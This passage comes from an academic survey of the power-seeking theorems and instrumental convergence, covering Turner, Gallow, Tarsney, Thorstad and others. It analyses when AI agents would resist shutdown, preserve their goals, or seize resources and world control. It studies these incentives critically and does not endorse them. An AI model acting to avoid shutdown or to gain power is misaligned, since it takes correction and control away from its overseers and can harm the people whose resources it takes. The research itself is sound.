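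At γ = 0, only the next state counts, and the agent compares the reward for shutdown with the reward at the entrance. Both come from the same distribution, so shutdown is best with probability 1/2, regardless of the room's size. As γ approaches 1, the reward at the entrance hardly matters, and the agent compares shutdown with the best state in the room. Each of these *n* + 1 states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the probability that shutdown is best falls to 1/(*n* + 1).

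Between these extremes, the answer depends on the distribution. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, shutdown is best with probability

1/2 − γ(*n* − 1) / (2(*n* + 1)).

| Discount factor | Room of 1 state | Room of 3 | Room of 9 | Room of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 37.5% | 30% | 25.5% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 27.5% | 14% | 5.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 25.3% | 10.4% | 1.5% |
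| Approaching 1 | 50% | 25% | 10% | 1% |

Counting permutations gives the same answer for a far-sighted agent. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten different rewards to shutdown and the nine states in the room, and shutdown gets the highest reward in exactly a tenth of them.

So the number of states matters only if the agent looks beyond its next step, and it matters more the further the agent looks. How far the agent needs to look depends on how long the better states take to reach. Suppose the agent has to spend ten steps at the entrance before it can move on. In the nine-state room with γ = 0.9, this delay raises the chance that shutdown is best from 14% to 36%. With γ = 0.99, the chance is only 14% even with the delay.

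POWER doesn't reflect this effect. In the same example, shutdown has a POWER of 0.5 and the entrance to the nine-state room has a POWER of 0.9, whatever the discount factor. So at γ = 0 the room offers the agent more power, but shutdown is still the best choice half the time.

### Which assumptions amount to generality

The agent in this example can go through a door and move around a room. The theorem doesn't require any other skill.

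| Assumption | What it concerns | Is it generality? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts optimally | Competence in one environment | Only if that environment is itself varied |
| Rewards can fall on any state | The set of goals under study | No |
| The agent gives great weight to the distant future | Planning horizon | No |
| Shutdown is a single state | How the researcher models the environment | No |
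| The agent can decline to be shut down | Action scope | No |

Of the theorems' assumptions, optimal action comes closest to generality. An agent that follows an optimal policy behaves as if it knew where every action leads and had unlimited time to work out the consequences. A few lines of code can find an optimal policy in a room with nine states, but nobody can find one in a very large environment. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lottery. Some policy picks the winning ticket, but it would be strange to conclude that the player has the power to win.

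They also describe an environment in which going left leads to two possible end states and going right leads to three. To reach two of the three on the right, the agent has to find one particular action for each, and the number of actions to choose from has about ten billion digits. By the original definition, going right gives the agent more power. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find those two actions, so going left gives it more. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a second version of POWER, calculated from the best policies the agent actually knows. This version counts an option only if the agent can find it, so power depends on the agent's model of its environment.

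The assumption that rewards can fall on any state is about which reward functions are counted, not about the agent. Suppose a developer doubles the range of possible rewards for shutdown in the nine-state example, so that this reward lies between 0 and 2 while the others stay between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, shutdown is then best 55% of the time instead of 10%. The theorem is still true, because it also counts the nine rearrangements in which a state in the room has the doubled range, and in each of those shutdown is best only 5% of the time. Avoiding shutdown can therefore be best for most reward functions as the theorem counts them, even if it isn't best for most of those that a developer would use.

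The example also lets the agent choose whether to be shut down, which operators don't normally let an AI system do. Turner and colleagues write that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible", which is a condition on the agent's action scope.

### From Pac-Man to the world

In the video game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze and dies if they touch a ghost. Turner and colleagues consider a position in which going left means immediate death, while the other directions leave thousands of outcomes open. They keep the rules of the game but replace its score with arbitrary rewards. For most of these rewards, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does best by avoiding the ghost. The theorem covers a program that can only play Pac-Man, so the proof itself doesn't require the agent to have general abilities.

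Turner and colleagues discuss the real world only after the proofs. They imagine an intelligent agent acting in the world, and conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They state that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. In his dissertation, Turner goes further and predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

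To show that a takeover is possible, he describes a machine with general-purpose intelligence that can read thousands of books in seconds and run on thousands of computers. He also argues that if people can think of switching off an AI, an AI smarter than any person would think of it too and prepare for it. These arguments are about action scope and model scope, and in the open-ended world a general system is a natural candidate to have enough of both. Generality enters the argument through these claims, which are separate from the theorem.

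The world also differs from a choice between two doors because people can often take one route and still reach the places the other leads to. In that case, gaining power may be a waste of time. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which one action leads to a state with access to three final states, and another to a state with access to only two of them. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the first state has a POWER of 3/4 and the second has 2/3. Yet the action that leads to less power is best with probability 2/3, because an agent that already knows which final state it wants can go there without the detour. People often save money because they don't yet know what they will need it for. An optimal agent with a fixed reward function has less of this uncertainty, so it has less need to keep its options open.

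*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results which depend on substantial assumptions about goals or the environment give only limited support to Bostrom's claim, which covers a wide range of both. It also argues that convergence results are more likely to predict how AI agents behave if the agents have a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power. The room example helps show why, since a far-sighted agent with three states to choose from besides shutdown should prefer shutdown for a quarter of its possible goals, but with 99 such states it should do so for only a hundredth.

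### Agents that don't act optimally

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the theorem doesn't depend on optimal action. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is *retargetable* from death to survival if some rearrangement turns every setting that leads to death into one that leads to survival. If there are *n* such rearrangements, and they never produce the same setting twice, at least *n* times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

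For example, suppose a Pac-Man agent can be killed by a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and these outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that picks the most valuable outcome survives in four of the six orders. But an agent that picks an outcome at random also survives two-thirds of the time. A procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting, and chooses death only for 1, survives at five of the six settings. An agent that chooses death at every setting isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

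This is a very weak condition. Even the random agent, which has no goal, model or planning horizon, has what Turner and Tadepalli call a power-seeking tendency. But it would behave the same way if staying alive became useless, whereas A2C would presumably have stopped using the button if the interruptions had disappeared. The random agent shows that larger sets of outcomes are easier to end up in, which falls short of instrumental convergence.

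Retargetability is more informative when applied to training. Turner and Tadepalli treat it as a property of the process that produces an agent, and power-seeking as a property of the agent. They argue that as training methods improve, developers will be able to direct agents towards more outcomes by changing the reward, which should strengthen the tendency to seek power. They add that a useful "general" agent could be directed towards many tasks. But a training process can be highly retargetable even if every agent it produces is narrow. For example, one method could produce an expert at any of a hundred games, with each expert able to play only one.

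### Goals learned in training

Developers don't pick reward functions at random, and an agent may not learn the goal they reward. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to take both facts into account. They consider the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In their example, the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end are both in the set. When other researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

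Krakovna and Kramar then place the trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that it can't get from there to any state it visited in training. Training therefore places no limits on the rewards there, and rearranging them always gives another compatible goal. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the rewards for shutdown and for a state that the agent can visit repeatedly gives a goal that doesn't. With *n* suitable states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

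For the nine-state room, this gives the same figure of 90%, but the theorem already guarantees it for any γ above 0.5. The threshold is so low because Krakovna and Kramar count the reward for shutdown only once, while a state in the room can give reward repeatedly. They also assume that no reward is negative. Otherwise, an agent that loses points at every step might do best to shut down.

Their result assumes that the agent has learned a goal and that training was equally likely to produce any goal in the compatible set. The proof also assumes that the agent acts optimally for its learned goal in states it has never visited. The agents Leike and colleagues trained couldn't do this, since they failed badly when the lava moved. Competence in unfamiliar situations is part of what "general" means, so this theorem comes closer than the others to assuming generality, but the new situation could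 still be another level of the same game.

### Regions and resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an earlier model that does not involve counting goals. It describes a universe divided into separate regions. The agent acts in all of them, and its utility is the sum of the values it places on their final states. Some actions need resources and some produce them. Resources include energy, matter, technology, and the means to reach new regions, so an agent can widen its action scope by acquiring them.

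An agent is *indifferent* to a region if nothing that happens there affects its utility. A *cheap lunch* is a plan that may need resources to carry out but returns them and produces new ones, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. Suppose the resources from a cheap lunch in a region would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without any outside resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent is indifferent to that region, every optimal strategy extracts resources from it. The result also holds if the agent cares about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose in the region.

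Their example is a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in its own region. Burning a bit destroys it and gives one unit of energy. Changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. Suppose the agent's region is 0000 and a neighbouring region, to which it is indifferent, is 0101. If the agent leaves the neighbouring region alone, it can burn two of its own bits to change the other two, and finish with two 1s. If it burns all four of the neighbouring region's bits, it can change all four of its own and finish with four 1s.

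Caring about the neighbour doesn't necessarily protect it. If the agent values a 1 there at 0.7 of a 1 at home, its best option is to keep the neighbour's two 1s, burn the two 0s, and finish with three 1s at home. This gives a utility of 3 + 1.4 = 4.4, compared with 4 for burning everything. Anyone in that region who needed the 0s would still lose them.

This model doesn't require generality either, because the agent has only two kinds of action. It does require an enormous action scope, because the agent can act everywhere at once. Since only the final state counts, delay has no penalty, and the agent faces no trade-off between acquiring equipment and using it. The agent also stands outside its environment, so the model handles self-preservation awkwardly, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede.

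They also accept that maximising expected utility in a realistic environment would require a system that was "more or less omniscient". Their model therefore describes what an agent would do if it could work out how, and can't show when a limited agent would start to behave this way. To apply the model to humans, they add empirical claims, such as that sunlight delivers about ten million joules to each square metre of land per day. They conclude that a powerful agent indifferent to people would probably find Earth's resources worth taking. In the model, the agent may trade, but only as long as it gains more by trading than by taking resources by force.

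Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, classifies this result as one about how an agent trades some values against others, and says it doesn't draw on instrumental convergence. That seems right about the decisive assumption, which is that the agent is indifferent to a region containing something useful. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption, but the model doesn't explain why an AI system would be indifferent to the region where people live.

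### Dreamland and other objections

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad makes three objections to the theorem about optimal policies. One, which he calls "premise shifting", is that arguments for AI catastrophe need agents to pursue power far enough to disempower humanity, but the theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. An agent could gain POWER, in the technical sense, to put itself in a better position to save the whales. Thorstad also cites Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

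Turner and colleagues could accept most of this objection, since they made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking would become plausible. The objection also does little to weaken the case that instrumental incentives exist, since avoiding shutdown is itself one of the means that Omohundro and Bostrom list.

Thorstad objects to how the model represents shutdown. His example keeps the room of nine states but replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of 81 states. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave it, and can only do harmless things there, like counting sheep. If all 90 states have independent rewards and γ approaches 1, the best state is in Dreamland with probability 81/90, or 90%. With 891 states in Dreamland, the probability is 99%. The same reasoning that implied most agents would avoid shutdown now implies that most would enter Dreamland.

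Thorstad considers two responses. A defender of the theorem could accept the conclusion, but then developers could remove the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland. Or the defender could say that an intelligent agent would regard all the dream states as much the same. If they share one reward, Dreamland counts as a single state and the probability falls back to 10%. Thorstad sympathises with this second response but thinks it gives up the way of counting that the theorem relies on.

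The objection succeeds against simply counting states, and it also applies to the room. If the agent's goal treats all nine states in the room as alike, shutdown is best half the time even for a far-sighted agent. The probability depends on how many different rewards each place has. If the goal distinguishes *d* kinds of state in Dreamland and *k* in the room, and the rewards are independent, Dreamland is best with probability *d*/(*d* + *k*) as γ approaches 1.

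The best reply is probably that useful agents will have goals that distinguish many more outcomes in the world than in Dreamland. A company that wants crates moved has to train its robot to care where the crates end up, and has no reason to train it to care which sheep it is counting. A robot that preferred Dreamland would be useless, so the company would keep training it until it preferred to work. If this is right, *k* is large and *d* is small, and the robot again has an incentive to avoid shutdown. But the reply relies on what developers want and how training works, neither of which is part of the theorem. A developer could also train the robot to work until someone asks it to stop.

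Thorstad's remaining objection is that what an agent would do under most permutations of its values need not show what it is likely to do. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and every state in the room at 2 or less. It will shut down, even though most ways of rearranging its values would lead it to do otherwise. The theorem would be a reason for concern if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those rearrangements, but Thorstad thinks this is often false. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more permutations that favour crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit a crime. In the 2024 paper, Thorstad adds that a theorem which assumes almost nothing about designers can show at most that they should use some judgement.

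The theorem on trained agents partly answers the objection, because it covers only goals that fit the agent's training. But it assumes that training leaves the new situation completely open and then selects a goal at random. Thorstad would presumably reply that a capable agent, like a person, learns something from training about how to behave in new situations.

Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. How hard depends partly on how extreme the rewards for other outcomes can be. In the nine-state example, where rewards had an upper limit, doubling the range of rewards for shutdown made shutdown best 55% of the time, and it would still be best just over 50% of the time with 99 states in the room. If rewards instead follow an exponential distribution, which has no upper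 limit, and the designer doubles the average reward for shutdown, then shutdown is best 28% of the time with nine states and only 9% with 99. A moderate preference for shutdown can therefore be enough when other outcomes are only moderately attractive, but an agent with very many options is more likely to find one that outweighs it.

### Turner's later view

Turner has come to doubt part of this work. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, he and Tadepalli acknowledge an argument he had made that year, that capable reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce agents that are best understood as maximising their reward. Reward changes the network during training, but the agent may not pursue reward in new situations. A theorem about which policies maximise a reward function may then be of little use for predicting what a trained agent will do.

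A critic of the original theorem had already argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and require infinite computing power, and that optimality is therefore a poor guide to intelligent behaviour. Turner at first defended the theorem as a simplified model that researchers could gradually make more realistic. He later wrote that the critic had been right and that he had made a serious error by not listening. He still thinks the theorems are interesting, but as results about an agent's internal utility function and the concepts the agent uses to plan.

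An agent's options depend on which outcomes its model distinguishes. If the model contains only "off" and "still running", and the agent values each independently, shutdown is best for half of its possible goals, however many states there are in the room. If the model distinguishes nine outcomes in the room, and the agent's goal can value each of them differently, the share falls to 10% for a far-sighted agent. A system with broad knowledge will usually distinguish more outcomes, so generality could make the incentive to avoid shutdown more common. But a warehouse planner with a detailed model of crates and routes could distinguish just as many without knowing about anything else.

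## Does convergence hold when goals concern the whole world?

In the power-seeking theorems, a goal is mostly about which state the agent ends up in, but a goal can also be about how the agent got there and what happened to everyone else along the way. Ngo and colleagues worry most about goals of wide scope, because these give an agent more reason to gather resources. The decision theory in Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* suggests that widening what a goal can be about may also weaken that reason.

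### Small worlds and grand worlds

Gallow describes a goal as a function *D* that gives a number to every possible world, where a world is a complete way that things could turn out, as far as the agent can tell. If *P*(*W*|*A*) is the probability of world *W* when the agent chooses act *A*, the expected utility of *A* is

EU(*A*) = Σ *P*(*W*|*A*) × *D*(*W*),

summed over all the worlds.

Whether convergence holds can depend on how much detail a world includes. Suppose an agent calculates digits of π and could take a break to acquire more computers. If a world includes only the final number of digits, the same world could result from taking the break or working straight through. Gallow calls this a *small-world* decision, because the worlds leave out some relevant facts, including at least which act the agent chose. In a *grand-world* decision, the worlds include those facts, so no world could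 result from two different acts. The agent can then care about the break itself as well as the digits.

Gallow thinks that real agents face grand-world decisions, and that a small-world model rules out by assumption the possibility that the agent would rather not interrupt its calculations. He points out that much of the earlier formal work, including Turner and colleagues' theorem, starts from small worlds.

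He then asks what an agent would do if nobody had designed its goal. He assumes that every world has the same expected value, that values above and below this average are equally likely, and that the value of one world carries no information about the value of another. From these assumptions he proves five propositions:

1. If two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many goals make the first better and infinitely many make the second better.
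2. In a grand-world decision, every available act is the single best one for infinitely many goals.
3. Any two acts are equally likely to be the better one: Pr(EU(*A*) > EU(*B*)) = Pr(EU(*B*) > EU(*A*)).
4. In a grand-world decision where the values of worlds follow a normal distribution, an act is more likely to be best the less it leaves to chance, which Gallow measures by √(Σ *P*(*W*|*A*)²).
5. In a grand-world decision with *n* acts, each act has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the best.

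The third proposition holds because every goal has an equally likely mirror image, in which worlds that were above average are equally far below it, and vice versa. The mirror image reverses the agent's preference between *A* and *B*. The fifth proposition follows from the third, because *A* beats each of its *n* − 1 rivals with probability 1/2, and if it has beaten some of them, it is more likely to be a good act and so to beat the rest.

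Suppose an agent has four buttons. Three produce outcomes *a*, *b* and *c* for certain, and the fourth produces one of the three at random. If the agent cares only about the outcome, the fourth button is never the best choice, because the average of three different values is always below the highest. In the grand-world version, the agent might also like surprises, which can make the fourth button the best choice. The proposition guarantees at least a 12.5% chance of this, and with normally distributed values the chance is 18.5%, compared with about 27% for each of the other buttons.

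Convergence weakens when goals can concern more of the world. In its strongest cases, as in the small-world version, one act does at least as well as another whatever the goal is. No act has this advantage in a grand-world decision, because some goals will always favour the alternative for its own sake.

This doesn't contradict Ngo and colleagues, because a goal can be wide in how much of the future it covers or in how many features of the world it depends on. The goal of calculating as many digits of π as possible before the end of time covers a huge stretch of the future but depends only on the digits calculated. An agent with that goal could always use more computers and wouldn't object to any way of getting them. Gallow's result concerns goals that depend on more features of the world, including the agent's own methods.

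### The biases that remain

Gallow finds three biases even when goals are random. The first, from the fourth proposition, is towards acts that leave less to chance. He doubts that this bias helps Bostrom's argument, and thinks it may even count against cognitive enhancement, because an agent that improves its own intelligence can't easily predict what it will choose afterwards.

The second bias is towards keeping one's present goal. Suppose an agent will soon choose between *a* and *b*, and can first replace its goal with one that prefers *a*. If only *a* and *b* matter, an agent that already prefers *a* loses nothing by changing, and an agent that prefers *b* should keep its goal. If a coin settles ties, the agent keeps its goal 75% of the time and never has a positive reason to change it. In the grand-world version, the agent compares three results: keeping its goal and getting *a*, keeping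 it and getting *b*, or changing it and getting *a*. With independent values, each is equally likely to be best, so the agent keeps its goal two-thirds of the time. The bias remains but is smaller, and a third of goals now give the agent a positive reason to change.

Gallow's calculation assumes that the agent judges the change by the goal it has beforehand. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

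The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes of independent value, the agent waits on the first day with 90% probability, for the same reason that a far-sighted agent usually avoids shutdown in the nine-state room.

Gallow doesn't find a general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. His example for survival is Russian roulette. Each round, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play and risk death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most plans for this game begin by playing, so an agent with a random goal will probably play. The example shows that having more possible choices is different from staying alive. But the result depends on the safe option ending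 all further choice, and an agent that avoids being switched off usually has more to choose from afterwards.

The third proposition can also look stronger than it is. One reader of a draft of the argument in Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that comparing two complete plans is different from comparing two first moves. Any two plans may be equally likely to be preferred even though nearly all the best plans start with improving technology. This happens in the prize game, where taking the first prize is as likely to beat any particular later prize as to lose to it, yet nine plans in ten begin by waiting.

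Several readers also questioned the assumption that the value of one world carries no information about the value of another, since an agent would usually value similar worlds similarly. This assumption can change the result considerably, as a simplified version of a test case from the reader who raised the point about first moves shows. Suppose a robot can finish one metre to the left of its starting point, at the starting point, or one metre to the right. If it first fits stronger motors, each move takes it ten metres instead of one. It has three places to finish in either case. If all six results have unrelated values, fitting the motors is best half the time. If the robot instead wants to finish as near as possible to a target that is equally likely to be anywhere within 55 metres on either side of its starting point, the motors bring it closer for 90% of targets.

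Gallow replied that power-seeking plans are more numerous, which makes them more likely to be chosen, but also less predictable, which makes them less likely, and that he didn't know which effect was larger. He also asked critics of his way of sampling goals to say which distribution they would use instead. The request is reasonable because it turns the argument to what the goals of AI systems are like.

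### Four definitions of power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney also gives agents random goals but finds more support for convergence. Each agent moves through a decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches one of finitely many outcomes. Its goal gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises expected utility.

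Tarsney assumes less than Gallow about how the random goals arise, and doesn't require utilities to be independent. Any assignment of utilities to outcomes must be as likely as the same utilities rearranged, every range of goals must be possible, and the agent must prefer some outcomes to others.

From any point in a tree, the agent can choose among a set of *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney treats power as having a wider set of lotteries to choose from. He distinguishes three strengths of convergence. A kind of power is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose more of it as less, *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose more than less, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent is certain to choose more. Each condition must hold for every way of generating goals that fits his assumptions.

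| Kind of power | One situation gives more of it than another if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones | Strict |
| Interiority | It offers all the same lotteries, and can shift each of them slightly in any direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after the outcomes of the other situation swap labels | Weak only |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after the outcomes swap labels | Strict |

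An agent that can choose *a* or *b* has more power by inclusion than one that can only get *a*. The extra option helps the agent if it prefers *b* and otherwise makes no difference.

Interiority helps every agent that isn't indifferent between the possible outcomes. Suppose an agent would get one of three outcomes with equal probability, and a tool would let it raise the probability of any one of them to 40%, leaving 30% for each of the others. If the agent assigns the outcomes utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the tool raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.55. It would even accept up to a 9% risk that trying to get the tool leaves it with the worst outcome. Tarsney suggests that general-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power come close to giving this kind of power.

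Swapping labels allows comparisons between situations that lead to different outcomes, but an option can then give more power without being more likely to be chosen. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for the three outcomes. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down gives more power by permuted inclusion, because swapping the first two outcomes turns the lottery from going up into the first of these. But the third outcome has the same probability in every lottery, so the agent's choice depends only on whether it prefers the first outcome or the second, and it is equally likely to go up or down.

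These definitions also provide an argument for survival. A dead agent has only one lottery, which is whatever the world will do without it. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, it loses no options by surviving. Tarsney admits that this is somewhat idealised. The argument would fail if, say, an agent's owners planned to publish its designs only after switching it off, because staying on and doing nothing would then lead to a different result.

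### Whether outcomes record the means

The argument for survival also fails in a grand world. If outcomes specify whether the agent survived, a surviving agent can't get the lottery that death would have given it, because the agent is dead in every outcome of that lottery. Inclusion and interiority both require survival and death to share outcomes, which they never do in a grand-world decision.

In the small-world version of the tool example, every agent that cares about the outcome takes the tool. If each outcome also includes whether the agent took the tool, there are six worlds. If the values of those worlds are independent and normally distributed, as Gallow assumes, the agent takes the tool only about 54% of the time.

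Gallow and Tarsney agree more than their conclusions suggest, since in both models a random agent tends to favour having more to choose from. They disagree mainly about how strong and how general the tendency is, because they differ on whether a goal can value the means as freely as the end. At the end of his paper, Tarsney accepts that if agents could have any attitude to their own acts, no kind of power would be absolutely convergent. But an aversion to power seems to him no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents might still choose more power more often than less. The 54% fits this expectation, though it is a much weaker prediction than certainty.

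An AI system's goals are likely to fall between these extremes. If the value of each world is independent of the others, a world with a thousand paperclips made on a borrowed machine is worth no more, on average, than a world with none. But a company that trains an agent to make paperclips will train it to care about them whether or not it borrows the machine. Developers also train systems to avoid certain methods, such as lying. The gain from the tool in the example was 0.05, so the agent would refuse the tool if its aversion to using it were worth a little more than a twentieth of the difference between the best and worst outcomes.

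Thorstad reads Gallow as showing that arguments about power-seeking require substantial assumptions about what agents want, and adds that they may also require assumptions about how developers build the systems. This seems right about how strong the tendency to seek power is. Resources are attractive to an agent that mostly doesn't care how its goal is achieved, but for other agents their appeal depends on the details of the goal.

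### Why power has no complete ranking

Even if agents care only about outcomes, "more power" doesn't always have a clear meaning. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can be convergent, using a choice between two abilities. With three outcomes, they are as follows:

- *Rule one out.* The agent eliminates any one outcome, and the other two each have a probability of 1/2.
- *Boost one.* The agent raises any one outcome to a probability of 3/5, and the other two each have 1/5.

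| Utilities of the three outcomes | Rule one out | Boost one | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.8 | Rule one out |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75 | 0.7 | Rule one out |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Boost one |

An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants the best possible chance of the one outcome it likes. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0, ruling out one outcome is better whenever the middle outcome has a utility above 1/3.

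A complete ranking must put one ability above the other or call them equal, and each option is wrong about some population that can satisfy Tarsney's assumptions about random goals. Putting ruling out first is wrong for a population of agents that are nearly all hard to please, and putting boosting first is wrong for one that is easy to please. Calling the abilities equal predicts even odds, which is wrong for both populations.

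A numerical measure of power has the same problem. Tarsney considers measuring an agent's power by the highest probability it can give to an event, averaged over all possible events. In this example, ruling out an event scores 0.69 and making one more likely scores 0.65, but a hard-to-please agent would still choose to make one more likely. Turner and colleagues' POWER ranks every state, but only after the researcher has chosen a distribution of rewards. So in many situations, someone who knows nothing about an agent's goal can't predict which kind of power it will prefer.

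### More useful than what?

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's thesis also needs an account of what it is for an act to *promote* a goal. The obvious answer is that the act makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this doesn't specify which alternatives the act is being compared with.

Doing nothing seems a natural baseline, but it gives odd results. Suppose a job applicant will get the job only if he does nothing, because the university rejects anyone who writes to ask about the decision. Doing nothing is then exactly how he promotes his goal, yet it can't raise his chances above what they would be if he did nothing. Sharadin's solution is to make promotion a comparison between two acts. Doing φ rather than ψ promotes a goal *G* if

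Pr(*G* | φ) > Pr(*G* | ψ).

"Acquiring extreme resources promotes most goals" is then incomplete without a stated alternative. The claim is plausible if the alternative is acquiring nothing, but that tells us little about an agent that could also acquire a moderate amount. If the alternative is a moderate amount, the claim would be alarming if true, but Sharadin argues that it is false for many goals. For example, a person who wants to buy a stick of gum right now needs a dollar and gains nothing by pursuing a million.

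Gum is an easy case, but Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of π. Sharadin replies that even for open-ended goals, extreme resources may be better to have than moderate ones but worse to pursue. Gallow made a similar point about becoming a billionaire.

For instance, suppose an agent has a 10% chance of reaching its goal with no resources, 80% with moderate resources, which it can get safely, and 95% with extreme resources. If trying for extreme resources carries a 20% risk of total failure, the attempt gives the agent a 76% chance of reaching its goal (0.8 × 95%). That is better than seeking no resources but worse than seeking moderate ones. If the risk falls to 10%, the chance rises to 85.5%, and seeking extreme resources becomes the best option even though the agent's goal hasn't changed.

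Sharadin also examines a second account, on which an act promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. Owning many computers doesn't make the world more like one in which every grain of sand on a beach has been counted, so on this account acquiring computers doesn't promote the goal of counting the sand. But buying a train ticket doesn't make the world much more like one in which the traveller has arrived, either. Resemblance alone would therefore rule out many ordinary means to an end, and Sharadin notes that supporters of this account usually combine it with the one based on probability.

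Sharadin's demand for a comparison counts against informal statements of the thesis, which often leave the alternative to getting more unstated, and readers tend to fill in "nothing". The formal work of Gallow and Tarsney avoids this objection because both specify the agent's alternatives.

### Control of nearly everything

Some kinds of power are attractive compared with almost any alternative. Tarsney defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can guarantee its best outcome, so easy- and hard-to-please agents no longer disagree.

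The agents in the table would still accept different risks to gain absolute power. Suppose each can either keep the better of its two abilities or gamble on absolute power and get the worst outcome if it fails. The hard-to-please agent should accept up to a 40% risk of failure, because its expected utility would otherwise be 0.6. The agent with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 should accept up to 25%. The easy-to-please agent should accept no risk, because it can already be sure of an outcome worth 1.

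No real agent could bring about every outcome with certainty, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He therefore expects convergence to be most useful for predicting the behavior of agents that could gain such power. If AI agents live among many rivals, as people do now, even the strongest can't hope for such power. Pursuing power is then risky and rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life, so convergence is little help in predicting what it will choose. In the example, if rivals cut the chance of success to 5%, none of the three agents should try.

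An agent can have absolute power without taking power from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent can be sure of getting its outcome only if the others can't prevent it. Seeking power then involves disempowering them to some extent.

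What counts as near-absolute power also depends on the goal. A controller whose only goal is to keep a sealed room at 20°C may already have nearly complete control over everything relevant to that goal, and more power would help it little except to protect against interference. An agent whose goal concerns the whole world would need to control nearly all of it to have near-absolute power. An agent with a wider goal therefore needs greater reach before convergence predicts much about it.

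Breadth of competence therefore matters in these models because of the options it gives an agent. Skill in persuasion, engineering and computer security would give an agent more lotteries to choose from, and would lower the risk of failure that makes Sharadin's moderate option the better one. But Tarsney's definitions refer only to the lotteries, not to the range of skills that makes them available. Under these definitions, a specialised system that controlled the one resource everyone else depended on would have the same power as a versatile system that had gained that control by other means.

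## The case that generality matters, and the replies

Some writers think generality does more than supply an agent with options. Some of them think a system without general intelligence would never protect itself or gain influence, while others think general intelligence would stop a system from doing either.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument that AI threatens human survival from two premises:

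1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The second premise is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The first premise is about *general intelligence*, which is like human intelligence but greater, and the second is about *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If they are right, the argument is invalid.

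Müller and Cannon then try giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. If that meaning is general intelligence, they think the second premise is probably false, because people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to reject that goal, so a far more intelligent system should be able to as well.

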